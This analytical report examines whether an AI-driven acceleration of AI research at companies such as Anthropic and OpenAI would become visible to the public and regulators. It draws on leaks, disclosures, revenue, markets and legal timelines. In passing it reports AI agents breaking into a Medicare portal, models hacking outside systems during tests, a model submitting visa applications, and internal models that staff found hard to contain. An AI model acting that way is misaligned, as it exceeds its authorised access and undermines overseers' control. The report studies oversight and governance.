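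Part of the reason was that the project's director, General Leslie Groves, feared that Congress would cut off the money or investigate the project's leaders after the war. At later hearings on atomic spying, he argued that his security staff had focused on leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal employees. Most of the spies acted from political conviction. They wanted the Soviet Union to know about the bomb, and telling Congress would not have helped with that.

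So p depends on who receives the information. A secret can leak to a rival without reaching the people who would have to govern the technology. In an AI acceleration this would be particularly bad, because the rival would speed up and officials would not prepare.

An AI company would probably find secrecy harder than General Groves did on the Manhattan Project. He had the powers of a government at war, and spies on his project risked decades in prison or death. AI researchers can resign and post their reasons online. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that money may motivate AI spies more than it motivated nuclear ones, because penalties for spying on private firms are lower. Leaks to rivals and to the public are therefore both more likely than in the 1940s. However, President Roosevelt knew about the bomb, while a private developer might speed up its AI research without any elected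 official knowing.

### What people at AI companies have said

AI companies have been much more open than the Manhattan Project was. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has called recursive self-improvement in the broadest sense "a present phenomenon". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Anthropic also promised to publish more about how AI had sped up its work.

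More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open statement about automated AI research. The statement, which Clark reproduces, warns that the leading companies "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

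More disclosures came in September 2026. OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Hubinger posted in support, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That weekend, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both urged caution.

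The following week, Anthropic said that Claude leads 26% of its research and development work (Huamani and Ortutay, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). The companies may have disclosed some of this out of self-interest, since talk of fast progress attracts investors, but it is no longer a secret that AI is speeding up AI research.

Other information came out without the companies' permission. According to leaked material, Anthropic's Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, called Capybara, that were larger and more capable than the company's Opus models. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff had found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Its sources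 were more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies.

Those interviews allow a very rough estimate of p. If 24 of the sources were employees, out of 10,000 at the two companies, and they came forward over six months, p was 0.04% a month. At that rate, a secret known to 2,000 people would almost certainly come out within a year, while one known to 20 would have a 9% chance. All of these inputs are guesses, and a reporter who looks for worried employees will hear from more of them than would have come forward unprompted. But the result is consistent with the willingness of plenty of AI researchers in 2026 to discuss what frightened them.

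### A leaked model and a measured pace

A leak about one powerful unreleased model reveals no more about how fast a company is progressing than a single release does. To show that progress was accelerating, a leaker would need at least three dated measurements on the same scale.

| Disclosure in 2026 | Where it came from | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's place in a new tier | Leaked material | Greater size and ability than Opus |
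| Scores of successive Claude models | Anthropic | Progress 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before |
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | Agents' abilities and use |
| Coxon's resignation | An employee | A warning about the race |
| METR's assessment | METR, with Anthropic's permission | Progress 1.9 times as fast as before |
| Unreleased models at two companies | More than two dozen sources | Ability and danger |

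Both estimates of pace in the table reached the public because Anthropic allowed it. The leaks and the resignation gave outsiders reasons to worry, but no information they could use to calculate the pace.

The range from 1.9 to 4.3 comes from the system card Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April. The figure is 1.9 assuming progress sped up with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 assuming it sped up with Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI, but kept the details private. Nine days later it announced Opus 4.7, whose score was back on the old trend. If only one of these two models' scores had leaked, progress would have looked explosive if it was Mythos's and normal if it was Opus 4.7's.

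Leakers with access to the right documents could reveal more. In November, OpenAI published internal measures including agents' use relative to the cost of human labour, the number of research experiments, and its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Developers collect such figures routinely, so someone could leak a series of them. The best-known leaks so far, however, have been about models and incidents.

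The companies' own disclosures have left outsiders with a limited view. OpenAI and Anthropic each published internal figures, yet the following month TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described a report on the companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as "a rare look".

### Why a disclosure might change nothing

People may also hear about an acceleration and not believe it. Transformer writes that anyone who raised self-improving AI in Washington or Westminster would probably meet "chuckles and Skynet jokes". Axios called Anthropic's announcement partly "a positioning play", because the company has built its brand on being responsible. An official could dismiss a company's warning as marketing and a former employee's as a grudge. Repeated warnings may also make people pay less attention, so that a report of a real intelligence explosion sounds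 like something they have heard before.

Soviet intelligence had a similar problem with its stolen designs, which might have been American disinformation. It helped that two spies supplied the plutonium bomb design, because the Soviets could compare the two versions. Soviet scientists still checked the material so thoroughly that the historian Michael Gordin questions whether the spying saved them any time, though he accepts that it reduced their uncertainty.

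A journalist can compare anonymous accounts, as Mills did, but usually cannot repeat a company's experiments. A leaked document is better evidence than an employee's impression, though outsiders might still dispute whether it was complete. A rival company, however, can test a leaked training method on its own chips. It may therefore be easier to convince a competitor that a leaked method works than to convince a legislature that AI progress is accelerating.

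Automation would also reduce the number of people who need to know, so the chance of disclosure would be closer to that for 20 people than for 2,000.

### Kokotajlo's case that secrecy is the default

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in April 2025 that a company with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would hide it for some months while using it to build even more powerful systems. He made the prediction in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, where he defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expected the company's leaders to keep the system secret because they would fear a public backlash, more intense competition, and enemies who might try to shut the project down.

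Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability then typically existed for about three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected developers of AGI to try to keep it secret for longer. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Some government officials would therefore know about the system, but the secrecy would exclude most of the people who might object.

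Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would make companies race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knows, just as the Soviet Union learned about the atomic bomb before Congress did. If so, secrecy would do little to slow competitors and would keep independent scientists from finding mistakes.

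A company has a real reason to hide its training methods from close rivals, but those rivals would gain much less from learning how capable an internal model is or why its developer considers it safe. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish this information about capabilities and safety, and does not ask them to release their models' weights.

The disclosures since then only partly fit Kokotajlo's prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have talked publicly about automating research while people still do much of it, and they have announced some internal results quickly, publishing their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days after the core discovery. Information about the pace of progress took longer to appear. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, but Anthropic's first figures appeared about six months later, and METR's independent estimate only after 13 months.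 Some delay was unavoidable, because nobody can see a trend until several models exist. Since Kokotajlo's prediction concerns AGI, openness about weaker systems can't refute it.

Kokotajlo's proposals go well beyond what companies now do. He wanted developers to publish their best internal scores once they passed agreed benchmarks, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. By comparison, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. He also wanted each company to publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its systems do not endanger the public, and to let employees criticise it online without prior approval. Coxon and Hubinger have shown that some staff will speak publicly, but the public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more reassuring than the private one.

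The companies' debates about keeping future models internal suggest that the pressure towards secrecy may be growing. *AI Isn't Just Improving* cites a 2026 paper by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 17 of 25 researchers expected advanced coding or AI research systems to become increasingly reserved for companies or governments. Kokotajlo acknowledges that he could be wrong if developers can train AGI only by having it learn continuously from millions of customers, because they would then find it very hard to hide.

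## Would the gains show in products, revenue and markets?

An acceleration might become public through sales, even without leaks or inspections. More capable models are worth more, and developers need revenue to pay for chips. A developer that made a large advance should therefore want to sell it, and customers, competitors and investors would notice. The argument depends on the developer selling its best models soon after making them and on buyers being able to recognise faster progress.

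### The bill for chips

Anthropic is under heavy pressure to sell. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's compute commitments had reached $895.4 billion. About $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), while its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

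Better models can also bring in money quickly. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from customers who pay for what they use. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If a new model could do more of their work, they could start paying for it the day it was released.

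But these bills constrain a developer over years, and an acceleration might take only months. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand before it sold any shares to the public. That would cover payments of $69.8 billion a year for almost two years. Anthropic would also have to pay salaries, but sales of older models would bring in some money. Anthropic could probably keep a new model to itself for six months without running out of cash.

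### Faster research, slower sales growth

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. The company's revenue did not follow the same pattern.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, when METR's staff were already at the company studying its faster research. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on several Claude models that people disliked, data-retention issues with Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter.

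Most of these reasons concern how Anthropic's products compared with its competitors', and revenue largely depends on that comparison. If every developer's products improved twice as fast, none would necessarily win customers from the others, and competition might pass much of the benefit to buyers through lower prices. Revenue can also rise sharply without any acceleration in research, because customers find new uses for existing models or the developer gets more chips to run them. An observer who took revenue as a measure of research speed would have been wrongly alarmed by the second-quarter figure and wrongly reassured by the third-quarter one.

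### What Anthropic told investors

To sell shares, Anthropic had to write about the acceleration itself. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains in detail. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one, compared with a baseline without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

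Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its amendments contained three versions of the warning within 15 days.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already missed one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

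Anthropic based the last decision on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published a system card judging that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not itself meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's news or policy pages. People who followed only its product announcements could have missed the decision.

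The decision came about a year after the faster pace began. METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark score for a finished model reflects research the company did months earlier, so a threshold that allows for expectations can give earlier warning than one that requires proof.

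Investors learned the conclusion but not the evidence for it. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

As a listed company, Anthropic must now report to investors every quarter. That makes further disclosures more likely, but the reports appear weeks after a quarter ends, so an acceleration that began in early January might first show in accounts published in May. American securities law also punishes misleading statements more readily than silence, and it does not generally require a company to announce every important development immediately.

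Developers sometimes want investors to know that AI is speeding up their research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presented "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement, as its core business plan, and told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed to do this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in late November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Such announcements also help to sell shares and products, so they are poor evidence of how strong the loop is.

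### One jump or a steeper trend

Outsiders can test released models for themselves. But Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and then kept rising at the old rate. He was sceptical of that reading, and argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule it out.

A one-time jump in capability is hard to tell apart from a lasting increase in its growth rate. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 15 points a year. In one case, it jumps by 8 points and then returns to its old rate. In the other, it doesn't jump, but its rate doubles.

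| Months later | One jump, then the old rate | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.5 points | 15 points |
| 12 | 23 points | 30 points |
| 18 | 30.5 points | 45 points |

After six months the totals are almost the same. The difference becomes clear only with later models, which the developer can test months before anyone else. Without those test results, even specialists can misjudge the trend. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

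AI companies usually have a model for months before releasing it. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies first. They also mention an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition in 2025, months before its planned release. Constantin (2026) writes in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. In between, it limited them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

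Anthropic published test results for Mythos in April, partway through those four months, so the public learned of its capabilities about two months before most customers could use it. But Anthropic chose to publish early, and a company could wait until the day of release.

A fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it hides more progress as research speeds up. If research ran ten times faster, a four-month delay would put the public behind by 40 months of progress at the old pace. The next release would be too big an improvement to overlook, but that warning would come after most of the acceleration had happened.

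Safety measures can lengthen the delay. Constantin reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. It also decided to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. If such a model reached the public four months after training, Anthropic's researchers would still have it for about three and a half months before most customers did.

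### When a model is worth more in the laboratory

Amodei acknowledged that the Mythos delay hurt Anthropic commercially, writing that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was describing a delay for safety, but a developer might also delay because it expected to gain more from the model's research than from selling it. Delaney and Acharya expect this incentive to grow as models approach human-level ability at technical work.

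A rough calculation suggests that the incentive to keep a new model private could already be strong. Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion shortly before June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so a 1% increase would be worth almost $10 billion. Its revenue from all products averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If keeping a new model private for one month raised the company's expected value by 1%, the company would gain more than that month's total revenue. It would lose only the extra sales the new model would have brought, because it could keep selling the old ones.

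Nobody knows whether a month of exclusive use is worth 1% of a company's value. It is probably worth far less if a competitor already sells an equally good model. A company that withheld its model would then protect very little and might lose customers for good. Close competition is therefore a stronger reason for companies to keep selling their models than the need to pay for chips, at least over a few months.

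A shortage of compute makes each chip more valuable for research, which is a reason to serve fewer customers. But it also makes revenue more valuable, because revenue pays for more chips. A developer that could get new chips within weeks would have a good reason to keep serving customers. If new chips would take 18 months to arrive and the developer expected its decisive advances within six months, chips bought with the extra revenue would come too late to help, and the developer would do better to use its existing chips for research.

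A company could also sell customers a smaller version of its best model, or limit how long the model could work on a task, while its own researchers used the full version. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. So even a model on general sale may achieve much more inside the company than any customer sees.

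### Better at algorithms than at everything else

An acceleration might also not show in products because the models are not getting much better at what customers want. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output in the wider economy. Only narrow capability is part of the feedback loop, so AI research could accelerate without a matching acceleration in economic growth.

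Their condition for accelerating algorithms is still that e, the response of new improvements to a gain in efficiency, must exceed 1. For broad capability to accelerate too, they require

e + h > 1

where h measures how the benefit to broad capability changes as algorithms improve. If each algorithmic gain helps the wider economy less than the one before, h is negative.

Suppose e is 2 and h is −1, so their sum is 1. Algorithmic efficiency might double in 12 months, then in six, then in three, while these doublings raise broad capability by 20%, 10% and 5%.

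| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken | Gain in broad capability | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 6 months | 10% | About 21% |
| Third | 3 months | 5% | About 22% |

Research inside an AI company could come to move four times as fast as at the start while customers still saw almost steady progress of about 20% a year. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this could happen if ordinary scaling were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of suitable data held it back in other practical work. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

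The same authors, however, expect a narrow acceleration to extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding. Companies pay a great deal for coding, so some of the gains would probably reach products and revenue. Progress could later spread to work that is harder to check. A narrow acceleration would look very uneven from outside, with software and mathematics improving much faster than fields such as management or medicine.

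Mathematicians might therefore notice the gains before economists do. Anyone with the right training, or a proof-checking program, can verify mathematical results such as the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Those results also revealed abilities that no customer could buy at the time. A run of such results is probably a better indicator of narrow capability than revenue is.

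Solutions to famous problems are still an imperfect measure of hidden models' progress. A developer decides which problems its models attempt and which answers to publish, and the problems differ too much in difficulty to serve as a scale. A model that proves a hard theorem may be mediocre at choosing experiments that need weeks of training to produce a result. These solutions make it hard to argue that hidden models are no better than public ones, but they don't show how fast the hidden models are improving.

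A developer could also hide a narrow acceleration with little loss of revenue. If a new model were much better at AI research but only slightly better at customers' work, the developer would lose few sales by keeping it private and might gain a great deal. The argument that commercial incentives would make progress visible is strongest for broad improvements, which would be easier to notice anyway.

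### Why interest rates might move

Financial markets could react before growth speeds up, because investors trade on what they expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates were the best place to look for such a reaction. Halperin later co-authored work with Cunningham.

Their argument starts from a standard formula in economics:

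real interest rate = impatience + (m × expected growth in consumption)

Impatience is how much people prefer to have things now, and m measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone, because they would not live to spend the money. Borrowers must offer both groups a higher rate, so either expectation should push interest rates up.

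The table shows how many percentage points the ten-year real rate would rise in a simple version of this model, with m set to 1 and normal growth to 2% a year. In the good outcome, growth is 30% a year for the whole decade. In the bad one, everyone dies before the bond matures.

| Chance that investors give the outcome | Explosive growth | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
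| 25% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 7 |

A 10% chance of an explosion has only a modest effect because savers still have to provide for the 90% chance of an ordinary decade, when they would need the money more. But if most investors came to expect an explosion, the rise would be large enough for anyone to notice the same day.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in January 2023 that interest rates were too low for investors to expect such an outcome within 30 years. Ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds then yielded about 1.3%. The yield reached roughly 2.5% that October and was a little under 2% at the end of 2025. If AI were the only cause, the net rise of about 0.6 points would imply a chance of roughly 6% in the simple model.

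AI was certainly not the only cause. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates in 2023 to bring down inflation, and the American government was borrowing heavily. Yields also peaked two years before the start of the faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic. The AI boom can raise rates even if nobody expects an explosion, because companies borrowing to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings.

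The link between growth and saving could also be weaker than the formula implies. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, not less, and so might people who think owning capital will soon matter more than earning a wage. Both responses would push interest rates down. In a narrow acceleration, even well-informed investors might correctly expect little change in economic growth.

Rates also can't reflect what investors don't know. An employee who knew of a secret acceleration could bet on higher rates, but one person's savings would not move a market worth trillions of dollars. Rising rates might show that many people have changed their minds about AI, but they are unlikely to be the first sign that one company has pulled ahead.

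### What share prices mix together

Share prices at least concern particular companies. Nvidia's rose more than tenfold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by nearly 80%. Investors expected large profits from AI, but an ordinary boom in chip sales is enough to explain that. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish prefer interest rates as a signal, partly because transformative AI could raise or lower share prices. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and shares would be worthless if everyone died.

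Anthropic's IPO was an unusually direct test, because investors already knew about the acceleration. AP (2026) had reported METR's finding on 5 November, and the company had declared its threshold met on 10 November. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83, and AP reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, 19 November.

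That was about 80% more than the valuation of $965 billion shortly before June. But quarterly revenue had grown by 47% between the second and third quarters. At the same multiple of quarterly revenue as before, the company would have been worth about $1.4 trillion. The remaining $330 billion or so includes tens of billions in new money from the share sale, and perhaps a premium for shares that are easy to trade. Some of it may reflect the acceleration, but nobody can separate that part from the rest.

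The shares then fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune. In between, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Someone who watched only the share price would have seen the company gain value, with no sign that it had promised to slow down.

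## Would being seen, or being slow, give governments time to act?

By 10 November 2026, anyone who followed the news could know that Anthropic's research had sped up, but a government would have needed much longer to slow it down. An outside body has to notice an acceleration, then respond by establishing the facts, deciding what to do and enforcing the decision. Even an acceleration that takes three years is too fast to govern if noticing and responding take four years.

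### Rules written for accidents

The shortest legal deadlines apply to incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California has required reports within 15 days since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's definition of a critical incident includes a death or injury that results from losing control of a model. A doubling in the speed of a company's research is not an incident, so neither deadline would apply.

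Two other parts of California's law, SB 53, come closer. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Officials might learn of an acceleration that way, but only if the company treated it as a catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees in safety roles who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who knows only that her team is working twice as fast might not be protected if she reported it. A year after the law passed, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) were still discussing in *Trust but Verify* how California should put it into practice.

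Even a clear incident can take months to reach the officials it concerns. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's 15-day reporting rule would probably not have helped, because companies send those reports to California and a breach with minor effects may not count as critical. If an acceleration in AI research lasted three months, a delay that long would take up all of it, and faster research is harder to recognise than a break-in.

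### From suspicion to an order

METR took eleven weeks to establish the facts at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the assessment still had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. A regulator would probably need longer if the company did not cooperate.

The European Commission has had strong powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate them, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But it has used these powers slowly. On 30 July, Anthropic began disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. By mid-October, the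 Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month at the earliest. The Commission therefore needed at least four months to open an investigation into events the companies had disclosed themselves.

A regulator may also lack power over the models that matter most. Some lawyers argue that the EU's law exempts testing done for research, as The Next Web notes in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). A threat to block sales also has little force against a model the company doesn't intend to sell.

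Legislatures decide even more slowly. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published draft AI legislation on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In early December, Congress had passed none of the three serious proposals it had on frontier AI.

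The White House can move faster. In October its AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the order to an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Officials could see at once what had gone wrong in that case, but the problem would be much less clear in an acceleration.

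Laws also take time to come into force after they pass. The strongest of the three proposals in Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which would have meant June 2028 if Congress had passed the draft on the day they wrote. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

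Small penalties can also make a rule ineffective. New York's fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### Three timetables

These delays allow a rough comparison of three ways a government might respond. The figures are in months.

| Way of responding | Notice | Establish facts | Decide | Enforce | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
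| Pass a new law | 6 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 33 |
| Use existing powers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Use auditors already inside and an emergency power | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Six months is roughly how long Anthropic took to publish figures showing that its pace had increased. The three months for establishing facts in the first row come from METR's assessment, and the four months in the second row come from the Commission. Congress has already spent six months on its proposals without passing one, so the first row is optimistic. The last two steps in the second row and all of the third row are guesses.

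The next table compares these totals with accelerations in which outside action comes too late after 3, 12 or 36 months.

| Time until action comes too late | New law | Existing powers | Auditors and emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 months late | 11 months late | 2 weeks to spare |
| 12 months | 21 months late | 2 months late | 9.5 months to spare |
| 36 months | 3 months to spare | 22 months to spare | 33.5 months to spare |

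Earlier notice or a slower acceleration would help a government that can use existing powers much more than one that must first pass a law. If officials learned of a 12-month acceleration after one month instead of six, the first government would finish three months early instead of two months late, while the second would be 16 months late instead of 21. If they learned of it after six months but it lasted 18 months, the first government would finish in time, while the second would still be 15 months late.

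A government can also do some of this work before an acceleration begins. If the new law were already in force, the total in the first row would drop by the 24 months for deciding and enforcing, to nine months. Officials would still have to decide how to apply the law to a particular company, and the company might challenge them in court. But they would have a chance of acting within a 12-month acceleration, unlike officials who start drafting the law when the warning arrives.

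### The month after METR's report

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and it reached the British prime minister within 25 days. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to him for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), their evidence included METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

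The next day Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" of four safeguards to keep people in control of AI (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). He called for urgent international agreement (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The political response was quick, but other countries would still have to negotiate an agreement and put it into effect.

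Most of the other actions that month had begun earlier. On 3 December the White House set dates for a safety accord that six companies had signed on 29 September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
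| 31 December 2026 | Say when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee check compliance |

The companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments are voluntary, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

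The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle fast AI development. If those days run from the charter's adoption, they end in mid-February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force also commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. The pace of AI research is not one of the three subjects, though it could come up under the control of models.

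The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act in Congress published an outline of the bill two weeks after METR's report. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions models that hacked other companies and warnings from experts, but not METR. A coalition of campaign groups had already asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory audits on 16 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

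On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI developers to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings from company leaders, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs probably began preparing the suit before METR's report came out a week earlier. A court could in principle order a halt sooner than Congress could pass a law, but such an unusual claim would probably face long appeals.

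The companies acted faster. After five days, Anthropic declared that its threshold for accelerated research had been met, and after 25 days Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next models by at least six weeks. By the end of November, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its models to get that rating. Of the actions described here, only Anthropic's delay directly slowed a developer's training, and the delay was voluntary.

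Governments were still setting up audits and drafting powers when they learned of the acceleration, more than a year after it began. It would be unfair to conclude that they failed to respond to an emergency, because METR had agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and a doubled pace doesn't obviously justify halting a company's work.

### Getting facts to officials sooner

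Chan and colleagues want governments to supervise frontier companies through embedded auditors, who would work inside the companies continuously. These auditors could notice a change in pace within weeks, and they could establish the facts faster because they would already understand the company's systems. METR's stay at Anthropic was a short version of this arrangement.

A company can invite auditors without any new law, but it can also limit what they see, as Anthropic did when it cancelled one of METR's planned checks. A law could guarantee access. The SAFE AI Act would let government evaluators test models before a company used them internally, which matters if the company never plans to release them. The auditors in the White House accord are supposed to monitor model safety, but the published commitments don't require them to measure the pace of research.

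Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. Each piece of information would help officials interpret the others. If AI did far more of the work but models improved no faster, something else would be holding research back. If AI systems began choosing which projects to pursue, that might warn officials before the pace of improvement changed.

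AISI published *Technical primer* (2026) on 30 November to explain what evidence would help governments and the public follow these changes. It notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The letter to Burnham the day before had cited the 26% of Anthropic's research that AI leads, along with three measures from OpenAI:

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Agents' work directed by each OpenAI researcher per working day | Almost six eight-hour days, up from half a day early in 2026 |
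| Multi-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help | Almost half |
| Value of OpenAI's research-agent use in September | About twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares |

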